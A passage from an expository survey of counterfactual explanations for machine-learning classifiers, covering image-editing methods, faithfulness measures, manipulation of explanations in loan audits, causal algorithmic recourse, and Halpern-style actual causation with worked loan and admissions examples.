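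Another approach changes the classifier. In adversarial training, engineers add slightly altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, so that imperceptible changes are less likely to flip the output. The search for a counterfactual then has to make a larger change, which people are more likely to recognise. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a related method that runs a gradient search for counterfactuals during training and rewards the model when they are plausible. Both methods can improve the explanations of a future classifier, but they cannot explain a decision that an earlier one has already made.

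### A recent image method

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a model predicts the direction a noisy image should move in to become a clean one. The method works on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation:

1. Compress the original image and mix it with random noise, in proportions of 60% to 40%.
2. Use the flow model to predict the direction towards a clean image, and estimate the finished image from it.
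3. Compute the direction that would make the classifier more likely to give this estimate the target label.
4. If the two directions oppose each other, weaken the part of the classifier's direction that points against the flow.
5. Take a small step in the combined direction, and return to step 2 until 20 steps are complete.
6. Decompress the result, and restore the original pixels outside the region selected for editing.

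The reduction in step 4 depends on the angle between the two directions. CLEAR removes half of the opposing part if the cosine of that angle is −0.25, and all of it if the cosine is −0.5 or below. CLEAR selects the editing region from a heat map of the pixels that matter most for the target label. It keeps the top 5% of pixels for adding or removing a smile, 12% for changing apparent age and 30% for changing one animal into another, then adds a small margin.

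The table compares CLEAR with four image methods on two tasks: changing whether a face is smiling, and turning sorrel horses into zebras or the reverse. ACE filters the classifier's gradients through a diffusion model, while MaskDiME and RCSB change only part of the image. FID measures how much the statistics of the generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower values are better.

| Method | FID, smiles | Labels flipped, smiles | FID, horses and zebras | Labels flipped, horses and zebras |
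|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| ACE (Manhattan) | 3.21 | 95.0% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

CLEAR ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME on the smile task. RCSB produced more realistic animals by this measure and also had the lowest FID on two other pairs of animals. When Zeng and colleagues changed step 4 to leave the opposing part at full strength, the FID for smiles rose to 4.47, and when they always removed that part, the share of flipped labels fell to 95.6%.

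These figures show that the images look real and that the labels change, but they do not measure whether the edits match what the classifier relies on. CLEAR weakens the classifier's influence where it conflicts with the flow model, which is also where unusual behavior by the classifier might appear. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that the background stays unchanged by construction, so its stability is not evidence that the method selected the right region.

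### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a digit classifier responds strongly to a faint pattern of dots that never appears in real handwriting. A generator trained on real digits cannot draw the dots, so a search through its latent space will return a well-formed seven, even though the dots alone would have flipped the label. The explanation is true because the label does flip for the seven, but much of what the viewer sees comes from the generator's training data. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also warns that explanations from generative models can depart from the classifier's decision logic.

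Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the target class. To measure this, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them, with added noise, to raise the classifier's score for that class. The resulting samples represent what the classifier has learned about the class. A counterfactual's average distance to these samples is its unfaithfulness, and its average distance to real examples of the class is its implausibility. Their method, ECCCo, uses no separate generator and adds two penalties to the usual objective, one for inputs with a low score for the target class and one for inputs on which the classifier is uncertain.

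The results below are for California housing data, and lower values are better. Altmeyer and colleagues used a group of ordinary networks and a group of networks trained to both classify and generate examples. REVISE searches the latent space of a generative model.

| Search method | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, generative networks | Unfaithfulness, generative networks |
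|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally plausible for both groups of networks, although the groups had learned very different things about the data. ECCCo's were implausible for the ordinary networks and much more plausible for the others. The realism of REVISE's counterfactuals therefore did not show which networks had learned realistic patterns.

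The faithfulness scores give less support to the idea that generators make explanations unfaithful. REVISE scored slightly better than the plain gradient search, and on handwritten digits the differences between all the methods were tiny. The measure also penalises counterfactuals for staying close to the original input, because it compares them with samples that are strong examples of the target class. A minimal change can therefore count as unfaithful even though it describes the classifier's behaviour correctly. Altmeyer and colleagues also note that their scores depend on the choice of distance and that the sampling requires access to the classifier's gradients.

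Restricting the search to realistic images does not rule out adversarial examples. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, so a minimal realistic change may flip the output only because of a local quirk. Their method trains a second network to imitate the classifier with smoother gradients, follows those gradients, and stops only when the original classifier's output has flipped. This favours broad patterns in the classifier's behaviour over local ones. Bender and colleagues also consider it more important for an image to reveal a classifier's reliance on the background than to look good.

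The case for plausible counterfactuals rests on what recipients need. Freiesleben argues that the alternative in an explanation should not be entirely unrealistic and that the person should, if possible, be able to reach it. A refused applicant gains nothing from learning about a combination of entries that no real person has. The classifier will also mostly receive realistic inputs in use, so its behaviour on them matters more to most people than its behaviour on strange patterns. These are good reasons to give applicants plausible counterfactuals, but weak reasons to give an auditor nothing else, since attackers can deliberately submit unrealistic inputs and an auditor needs to know how the classifier responds to them.

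### Small changes, retraining and manipulation

Even a plausible explanation may depend on trivial details of the input. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) studied searches that improve a candidate step by step, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues. Two nearly identical inputs can lead such a search to different local minima, one much further from its input than the other. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could build a classifier to exploit this.

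In their scenario, an auditor checks whether refused men and women need changes of similar size to be approved. The lender trains a classifier together with a small fixed adjustment, δ. The classifier must be accurate, and the counterfactual search must find changes of similar average size for men and women, but a much smaller change when the lender adds δ to a man's record. The training also pushes the adjusted record itself towards approval. In one loan model, δ altered a man's age by half a year. The auditor would see equal treatment, while the lender could use δ to make loans easier for men to get.

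Slack and colleagues tested four search methods on data about loans and violent crime. With the adjustment, the favoured group needed changes 2 to 20 times smaller than without it, and the classifiers lost no accuracy. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), a companion paper, gives reductions of 20.1, 2.3, 2.6 and 4.5 times. Adding random noise to the starting point, letting the search change fewer features and using a simpler classifier all made the explanations harder to manipulate.

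Exact searches offer stronger protection. If the nearest approved application is at a distance of 5 from one applicant, then the nearest one to another applicant 0.1 away is at a distance between 4.9 and 5.1. A tiny adjustment to an application therefore cannot make the smallest change needed for approval 20 times smaller, unless that change was already tiny. This guarantee requires that the search may alter every feature. If the search cannot change age, a half-year difference in age can greatly alter the smallest permitted change. The explanation can also switch from income to savings when changing either would secure approval at nearly the same distance, even though that distance hardly changes.

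Retraining causes a different problem, because the closest counterfactual input lies right at the decision boundary and a slight shift of the boundary can invalidate it. Suppose the bank updates its rule and multiplies savings by 4.8 instead of 5. An applicant who followed the original explanation and saved $30,001 now has a total of about $219,005, so the bank refuses the loan again, even though the explanation was true of the old classifier.

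*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tests for this weakness in image classifiers by checking whether a counterfactual image also flips the output of a retrained model. If it does, the paper treats this as evidence that the change involves robust features rather than peculiarities of one set of weights. It also requires all realistic images very close to the counterfactual to receive the new label. Freiesleben reports that attacks likewise transfer better between models when they go further past the decision boundary. Altmeyer and colleagues cite evidence that plausible counterfactuals are usually more robust too. They also cite several methods from 2021 onwards that aim for robustness directly.

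One can make a counterfactual robust by finding the smallest change that flips the output of every classifier in a set of likely successors. If the bank might use any multiplier between 4.8 and 5, an applicant with an unchanged income needs savings of $31,251. That is $1,250 more than the current rule requires, and the applicant will have saved it unnecessarily if the bank never changes its rule.

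## Acting on the explanation when features depend on one another

The refused loan applicant has an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, and would have got the loan with an income of $100,001 and the same savings. But someone who earns more will usually save more too. Karimi and colleagues build this into the example by supposing that people save 30% of their income. With F₁ and F₂ again standing for the applicant's actual income and savings, the equation is:

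F₂ := 0.3F₁ + U₂,

where U₂ stands for everything else that affects savings. If income rises by Δ, savings rise by 0.3Δ. The bank counts savings five times, so the applicant's total rises by Δ + 5 × 0.3Δ = 2.5Δ. The total is $25,000 short, and any rise in income above $10,000 closes the gap. At an income of $85,001, savings come to about $28,000 and the total to just over $225,000.

The counterfactual explanation specified a rise in income two and a half times as large. An applicant who followed it would get the loan with a total of about $262,500, after far more effort than necessary. With other kinds of dependence, an applicant who follows the explanation may not get the loan at all. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and savings fall by 10 cents for every extra dollar of income. Each extra dollar then adds only 50 cents to the total. An applicant who raised their income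 to $100,001 would reach a total of about $212,500, and the bank would refuse the loan again.

### Searching for an action

Recourse means the actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues state the problem of finding it as:

minimise cost(A) over all feasible actions A, subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x).

Here A is an intervention on one or more facts about the person, and x_A is the set of features the person has afterwards. This search measures what the person has to do, while the search for a counterfactual input, which has the same form, measures how far the input moves. When the applicant's income rises to $85,001, the extra $3,000 in savings adds to the distance between the two applications but not to what the applicant has to do, because the savings follow from the higher income.

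To evaluate an action, the search has to work out x_A. Karimi and colleagues use Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background conditions from the person's actual features. For the applicant, U₂ = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for each fact that the person changes. Here, F₁ := 85,001.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the equations again with the same background conditions. Savings are 0.3 × 85,001 + 2,500 = $28,000.30, the total is $225,002.50, and the bank grants the loan.

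These steps give a single answer only if the features determine the background conditions, as they do when each equation adds its background term. They also assume that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

Suppose a person acts on a nearest counterfactual input by changing exactly the features that differ in it and letting the other features respond. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, the person ends up with the counterfactual input if and only if the changed features have no effect on any other feature. A feature downstream of the change moves when its causes move, so the person ends up with a different input. The remaining features keep their values because their causes do.

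Adding $5,001 to savings meets the condition because savings don't affect income. Earning $25,001 more does not meet it, so the applicant loses the guarantee, although the advice may still work, as it does when people save 30% of their income. The phrase "in general" excludes equations with flat stretches. For example, savings affect the safety deposit box only above $1,000,000, so raising them from $25,000 to $30,001 doesn't change the box entry.

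The applicant could also satisfy the explanation exactly by earning $25,001 more and keeping savings at $25,000. But they would have to get rid of the $7,500 they would otherwise have saved, which is an odd requirement for someone who wants a loan.

Karimi and colleagues use the example of a rice paddy to show how advice from a counterfactual explanation can fail outright. An agricultural team wants a higher yield, mainly by choosing where to plant. A model predicts the yield from altitude, temperature, sunlight and other features, and a counterfactual explanation recommends higher ground with everything else unchanged. But the air cools by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. Suppose the model adds one point for every 100 metres and two points for every degree, and the paddy is three points short of a good yield. The explanation recommends moving 300 metres up. The team gains three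 points for altitude but loses six for temperature, and ends up six points short.

A climate-controlled greenhouse would cut the link between altitude and temperature, as an ordinary intervention on temperature does in a causal model, but many actions add to a quantity without cutting any links. Suppose the applicant earns $5,000 more, which raises savings to $26,500, and then receives $2,501 from relatives. Savings reach $29,001 and the bank grants the loan. Modeling the gift as an intervention that sets savings to $27,501, the old balance plus the gift, would wrongly predict a refusal.

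Some features can change only as a result of other changes. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise when they save more. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish features a person can act on, such as a bank balance, from those that can change only indirectly and those that cannot change at all, such as race.

Karimi and colleagues tested the approach on German credit records. In one case, a classifier labelled a 32-year-old man a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. Acting on the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. The intervention that took the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people who were refused, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the best intervention when the classifier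 was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures assume that the causal equations, which they estimated by linear regression, are right.

### Three readings of the same sentence

"If your income had been higher, you would have got the loan" does not specify what happens to savings. Beckers distinguishes three ways to read a counterfactual explanation, according to which other features stay fixed. In his version of the model, savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, which is $2,500 for this applicant.

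| What stays fixed | Income needed | What the applicant has to know |
|---|---|---|
| All other features | $100,001 | Savings must stay at $25,000 |
| Nothing | $85,001 | Savings will rise to about $28,000 |
| A stated set: savings only | $100,001 | The deposit and the box don't matter |
| A stated set: the initial deposit only | $85,001 | Savings must be free to rise with income |

Holding all other features fixed is the usual reading in work on classifiers and matches the definition of Wachter and colleagues, but it guides action only if the person can hold everything else fixed. Letting everything else respond is the usual reading in the literature on causation, and it gives the applicant a target that is easier to reach. Specifying which features are held fixed covers both readings as extreme cases. Beckers takes this approach from the work on causation by the philosopher and computer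 scientist Joseph Halpern, who calls the fixed set the "witness".

An applicant told that an income of $85,001 is enough may conclude that savings are irrelevant. If the applicant gets the raise but spends $3,000 of savings on a holiday, the total is about $210,000 and the bank refuses again. Beckers therefore wants explanations to name the features that people must leave alone, as well as those that must stay fixed. Leaving savings alone means letting income determine them as before, whereas holding them fixed would stop them from rising. The full explanation would be: "With the same initial deposit, and if you let your savings grow as they normally do, an income just over $85,000 would have been enough."

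Beckers proves that the three readings coincide when no feature affects another. Much early work on counterfactual explanations made this assumption, often without stating it, so there was no need to choose between readings.

### The case for doing without a causal model

Wachter and colleagues see an advantage in explanations that do not depend on knowing the causal structure of the world. A bank can rerun its classifier, but it usually has no similar way to test how a raise would affect an applicant's savings. If every explanation required a causal model, most people might receive none. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, also lets applicants use what they know about their own lives. Someone whose rent is about to rise can see that the income target is harder to meet than it looks. Wachter and colleagues accept that an accurate causal model could make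 counterfactuals useful to experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

Karimi and colleagues agree that the true causal model is rarely known, but argue that this is a problem for anyone who recommends actions. Anyone who bases advice directly on a counterfactual input also makes a causal assumption, either that the features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort or expense. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual", since finding them involves no causal reasoning about the world. The argument of Wachter and colleagues is convincing for explanations of what the classifier did, but it doesn't justify a lender in presenting the same explanation as a plan of action.

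### Recourse when the equations are uncertain

If the applicant saves only 20% of any extra income, each extra dollar adds $2 to the total, and an income of $85,001 leaves the total about $5,000 short. A small error in the causal model can therefore make the advice that requires the least change fail. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that more data cannot always remove such errors. When the changed features affect other features, only the true equations can in general guarantee recourse, regardless of the amount or kind of data available.

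Their proof constructs two causal models that predict the same results for every observation and experiment but different outcomes for one individual. In a simpler example, a number from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely, represents a person's circumstances apart from their job. Savings in the old job are $1,000 times this number. Savings in a new job are $2,000 times the number in one model, and $2,000 times the difference between 10 and the number in the other. Moving a random group of people to the new job would produce the same spread of savings in both models. But someone with $8,000 in the old job would have $16,000 in the new one under the first model and $4,000 under the second. No experiment can show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same person in both jobs under the same circumstances.

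Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues offer two partial remedies, both of which assume that researchers know which features affect which. The first uses Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to a range of possible curves, to produce a distribution of outcomes for the individual. The recommended action must push the average predicted score past 0.5 by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second estimates the average effect of the action on people who share the features that the action cannot affect, rather than predicting the individual's outcome. This requires no assumption about the form of the equations, but the action has to work for a group on average, so it tends to require more effort.

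They tested both on a simulated loan model with seven variables, including education, income, savings and the size of the loan. Because they had written the model's equations, they could check whether each recommendation would have worked. The table gives the share of recommendations that worked for three kinds of classifier and, for the linear one, the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the range of the features.

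| Causal knowledge used | Linear | Neural network | Random forest | Cost (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fitted straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Fitted curves | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The single fitted models recommended actions that took almost the same effort as the right ones but often failed. These actions are meant to only just reach the decision boundary, so a slight overestimate of a downstream effect leaves the person short of it. With the linear classifier, the Gaussian processes avoided this by leaving a wider margin, which took about 14% more effort. That increase is modest, but the researchers supplied the correct causal graph in the simulation. A wider margin would not give the same protection to a lender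 that had the direction of an effect wrong or overlooked a common cause.

### Tracing a change back to its background conditions

All the counterfactuals so far replace at least one equation. To evaluate what would have happened if the applicant's savings had been $30,001, the usual analysis keeps income at $75,000 and sets savings to that amount by intervention. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, develop an alternative, known as backtracking, that leaves every equation intact. It attributes the stated change to the smallest difference in background conditions that would have produced it. Some psychologists and philosophers favour this account of counterfactuals.

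For the applicant, the background conditions are U₁, which fixes income, and U₂, the other influences on savings. Reaching savings of $30,001 requires 0.3ΔU₁ + ΔU₂ = 5,001. Suppose incomes typically vary by $20,000 and U₂ by $2,000, and that we measure each change relative to that variation. The smallest combined change under Euclidean distance raises income by about $15,000 and U₂ by about $500. So the backtracking answer is that if savings had been $30,001, income would have been about $90,000. This is a reasonable guess about the income of an applicant with such savings, but it would be wrong as a forecast of what happens when someone deposits $5,001, since deposits don't raise salaries.

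Kladny and colleagues apply the method to images, using neural networks as the causal equations. In one of their datasets of handwritten digits, thicker strokes tend to be brighter. When they ask what an image would have looked like with brighter strokes, the backtracking answer makes the strokes thicker as well. Intervening on brightness alone would leave the thickness unchanged and could produce a combination that is very unlikely under the equations.

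The method can also start from the classifier's output, by supposing that the bank had granted the loan and working out what would have been different. With the same scales, the smallest change in background conditions that reaches the decision boundary gives an income of about $84,600 and savings of about $28,100. Kladny and colleagues show that the search of Wachter and colleagues is a special case of theirs. If no feature affects another, each feature is its own background condition, and the two searches measure the same distance. Backtracking can keep counterfactual inputs consistent with the causal relations between features, but a person deciding what to do still needs to consider interventions.

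### Changing the prediction or improving the outcome

A bank might use a classifier to judge whether an applicant will repay, but an action can change the classifier's output without affecting repayment. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) argues that recourse should improve the true outcome along with the prediction. In its example, an insurer predicts the risk of insuring a car. Defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, so the model learns to associate minivans with low risk. A driver who buys a minivan gets a lower predicted risk but drives as before. If many people do this, minivans stop being a sign of defensive driving, and the insurer's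 next model will no longer predict a lower risk for people who drive them.

The same researchers turned the argument into a method in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022). Earlier causal methods look for the cheapest action that makes acceptance by the classifier sufficiently probable. This one requires instead that

P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(A)) ≥ γ,

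where Y is the true outcome and γ is a chosen level of confidence. It recommends changes only to causes of Y, because changing anything else costs effort without making a good outcome more likely.

They compared the methods on simulated data with known equations. In one setting, an employer uses programmers' experience, education and activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website, to predict whether they have senior-level skills. In another, a classifier predicts Covid infection from vaccination, symptoms and other features. In the third, every feature is a cause of the outcome. The table shows results for ordinary counterfactual explanations and for improvement-focused recourse with γ = 0.95. "Similar models" are classifiers trained on the same data with comparable accuracy. Costs are comparable only within a setting.

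| Setting and method | Accepted | Accepted by similar models | True outcome good | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, counterfactual | 100% | 76% | 0% | 1.34 |
| Skills, improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid, counterfactual | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Covid, improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
| Causes only, counterfactual | 100% | 60% | 41% | 3.08 |
| Causes only, improvement-focused | 100% | 99% | 95% | 4.08 |

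Programmers who followed the counterfactual explanations polished their GitHub profiles, and none of them became qualified. This result depends heavily on the assumed costs. König and colleagues assigned a cost of 5 to each step of experience or education and 0.0001 to each additional code change on GitHub, so any method that minimises cost without regard to skill will choose GitHub. The setting where every feature was a cause of the outcome is more informative, because gaming was impossible there and still fewer than half of the people who followed the counterfactual explanations achieved a good outcome. The target in that setting was a predicted probability just over 50%, which gives a person roughly an even chance.

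Improvement also takes more work from the applicant. Someone who needs a job next month may prefer advice that works on the current classifier. König and colleagues reply that a company that guarantees acceptance to applicants who follow such advice commits itself to wrong decisions, and that without a guarantee the applicant may do the work and still be rejected by the next model.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when advice changes the data used to train the next model. Applicants follow their recommendations and reapply, and the company retrains its model on a mixture of old and new applications. One test used a model of college admissions fitted to real data, in which a third of the training data came from people who had acted on advice. The acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80% for both counterfactual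 explanations and ordinary causal recourse, but did not change for improvement-focused recourse. König, Fokkema and colleagues had again made it easier to change an effect of the true outcome than a cause.

Advice to change a genuine cause can also undermine itself. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, which is enough for the model to accept them all. The model rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and these applicants also tend to work less independently. If they all get a degree, only 18% of them become qualified. Once these new degree-holders make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of all degree-holders drops to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never received any advice. A method that required a high probability of improvement would not have recommended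 the degree to these applicants.

Avasarala and colleagues design the model and the advice together. Their procedure trains a model, computes how people would respond to its recommendations, retrains on the resulting features and outcomes, and repeats until the model stops changing. They prove that the procedure converges if people's responses are weak enough, but it still requires knowing how each feature affects the others and the true outcome.

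Restricting advice to real improvements would hide part of the classifier's behaviour. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup describe a person barred from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Improvement-focused advice might be to get vaccinated, but to contest the decision, the person would need the ordinary counterfactual explanation that a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk. Their 2021 paper recommends providing both, with guarantees only for the improvement-focused advice.

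### What recipients and courts take the statement to mean

People may take a counterfactual explanation of a system's prediction as evidence about causes in the real world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?*, with 364 participants in two experiments. Participants who saw counterfactual explanations became more likely to believe that the features the system used were real-life causes, although the explanations gave them no reason to think so. A note that such systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes, reduced the effect. A lender could add a similar note to its explanations at almost no cost.

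Celar and Byrne (2023) compared counterfactual explanations with "because" statements in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains*. Their four experiments, with 731 participants, covered decisions about drinking and driving, a familiar subject, and chemical safety, an unfamiliar one. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful. Counterfactuals helped them predict the system's decisions no better than "because" statements did, but led them to make more accurate decisions of their own. So the preference for counterfactuals is not good evidence that people understand the classifier better. The benefit for people's own decisions fits the view that a counterfactual brings to mind both what happened and the alternative. It also makes the mistaken causal beliefs in Tešić and Hahn's experiments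 more worrying, because people may act on them.

Under European law, these statements may now be enough to explain an automated decision. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement. The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

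A counterfactual explanation describes an input intervention, so a company can provide one without a causal model of the customer's circumstances. A bank would be correct to tell the loan applicant that an income of $100,001 would have been enough with the other inputs unchanged, even though $85,001 would have been enough for someone who saves 30% of any raise.

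## When the features that must change count as causes of the decision

The applicant who was refused a loan with $25,000 in savings would have been approved with $30,001, so it seems natural to say that low savings caused the refusal. Theories of actual causation are meant to specify when such claims about particular events are true. They don't cover general questions, such as how savings affect loan decisions on average. Joseph Halpern's definition, which allows some variables to be held fixed as a "witness", has become common in work on classifiers.

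### Halpern's definition

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply the definition to classifiers. Let X be a set of variables with the actual values x. These values are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

1. **Actuality.** X really has the values x, and the outcome really occurs.
2. **Dependence.** For some other values of X, and some set W of other variables (possibly none), the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken those other values while every variable in W kept its actual value.
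3. **Minimality.** No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would not have occurred but for X. A hiring example from Beckers shows why this test is not always enough. Billy rejects every religious candidate, Cindy rejects every candidate who is not religious, and the company hires only people whom neither rejects. Billy rejects a religious candidate. If the candidate had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected them instead, so religion fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Cindy did not reject this candidate and change their religion, the company hires them, so religion is an actual cause of the rejection. It is also a cause under Beckers's own definition. He argues that we should test for fairness by looking for actual causes, since this company would pass a but-for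 test.

### Classifiers with independent inputs

Holding W fixed makes a difference only if changing X would otherwise alter something in W. Changing one entry on a loan form does not alter the others, so the classifier's inputs are independent under input interventions, even when the facts they record affect one another.

A set of features is a minimal flipping set if some change to it flips the output and no change to a smaller part of it does. Its values meet Halpern's first condition because they are the actual ones, and they meet the second with W empty. If they failed the third, changing a smaller part of the set would flip the output while some other inputs were held at their actual values. Those inputs would keep their actual values anyway, so changing the smaller part alone would flip the output, which contradicts the set's minimality. A minimal flipping set is therefore an actual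 cause. The same reasoning in reverse shows that every actual cause made up of inputs is a minimal flipping set.

The refused applicant's income of $75,000 is one actual cause of the refusal, and the savings of $25,000 are another. The two together are not a further cause, because changing either alone would have been enough to get approval. Yet the nearest counterfactual input under Euclidean distance changes both, raising income by $962 and savings by $4,808. Minimising distance can therefore change more features than any one cause contains.

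Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, avoids this by minimising the set of changed features, whatever their new values are. In one of his examples, a classifier has three yes-or-no features, and three altered records flip its output. One record changes only the second feature, and the others change the second along with the first or the third, so only the second feature's value is a cause. Chockler and Halpern's minimality condition covers smaller sets only at the same new values, which would let the applicant's income and savings count as a joint cause. The two conditions agree when every feature has two possible values.

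### When either value would have been enough

Beckers describes an applicant with an income of $250,000 and savings of $125,000. The total is 250,000 + 5 × 125,000 = $875,000, far above the required $225,000. Either the income or the savings alone would have secured the loan, so if neither amount can be negative, changing just one of them cannot lead to a refusal. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

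Changing both income and savings can flip the decision. With an income of $225,000 and no savings, the total no longer exceeds the threshold, and this is the nearest counterfactual input under Manhattan distance. The two features form the only minimal flipping set, so by Halpern's definition their values are jointly an actual cause of the approval, and each value alone is only part of that cause.

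Which features count as causes depends on which values the form accepts. If applicants could enter debts as negative savings, an entry of −$5,000 would be enough to bring the total down to $225,000 and flip the decision. Savings would then be a cause on its own, and income would not be part of any cause.

A value's degree of responsibility depends on how many other values must change with it to change the decision. It is 1/k, where k is the number of values in the smallest actual cause that contains the value, and zero if no actual cause contains it. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, writes it as 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is the smallest set of other changes needed before changing the value affects the decision. The refused applicant's income and savings each have a responsibility of 1. For the approved applicant, each value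 needs one further change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. These two scores are equal even though the savings contribute $625,000 to the total and the income only $250,000, because the measure depends on the number of changes and not on their weight.

Beckers proposes a different definition of actual cause, which compares the actual value with a specific alternative. An income of $250,000 rather than $200,000 is a cause of the approval, because $250,000 guarantees the loan whatever the savings are and $200,000 does not. An income of $250,000 rather than $230,000 is not a cause, because both amounts guarantee the loan. This comparison could help an applicant considering a lower-paid job who wants to know whether they could still spend their savings.

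### Flipping sets and sufficient sets

A sufficient explanation of a decision is a minimal set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. The approved applicant's income of $250,000 is one such explanation, and the savings of $125,000 are another. For the refused applicant, neither income nor savings alone guarantees a refusal, because a high enough value of the other would secure the loan, so the only sufficient explanation contains both.

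Logic-based explanation studies these sets by treating the classifier as an explicit function whose properties can be proved. Researchers in this field call a sufficient explanation "abductive" and a minimal flipping set "contrastive" (Kelly and Chockler, 2025, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*). A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa, a relation called hitting-set duality.

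A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every flipping set. If some flipping set shares no feature with S, we can flip the output while leaving S unchanged, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some other input agrees with the original on S but receives a different output. The features on which those two inputs differ form a flipping set that shares no feature with S. Exchanging the roles of sufficient and flipping sets proves the other half.

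A university admissions classifier in Albini, Rago and colleagues, in *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, makes a good test. It has four yes-or-no inputs: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and meeting the required grade average. Their table of all 16 possible applicants shows that a student with all four gets in, and that losing any one of them makes no difference. Three sets of values are sufficient for admission:

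- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

A minimal flipping set has to include at least one feature from each line. Work experience and grades together do so, as does either of them paired with the exam or with being a first-time applicant. The table confirms that losing any of these five pairs leads to rejection. The remaining pair, first application and exam, includes nothing from the first line, and a student who lacks only those two still gets in.

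| Case | Minimal flipping sets | Sufficient explanations | Responsibility of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | income; savings | income with savings | 1 |
| Approved loan | income with savings | income; savings | 1/2 |
| Admitted student | five pairs | one pair, two triples | 1/2 |

Because of the duality, a complete list of one kind of set determines the complete list of the other. A single counterfactual explanation gives much less information. A student who learns that they would have been rejected without work experience and good grades cannot tell that their exam result also helped them get the place.

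Complete lists can be very long. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, consider a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. If an image has ten pixels and all are green, any five are sufficient, which gives 252 sufficient explanations. A flipping set needs six pixels, and there are 210 sets of that size.

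### Which causal notions coincide

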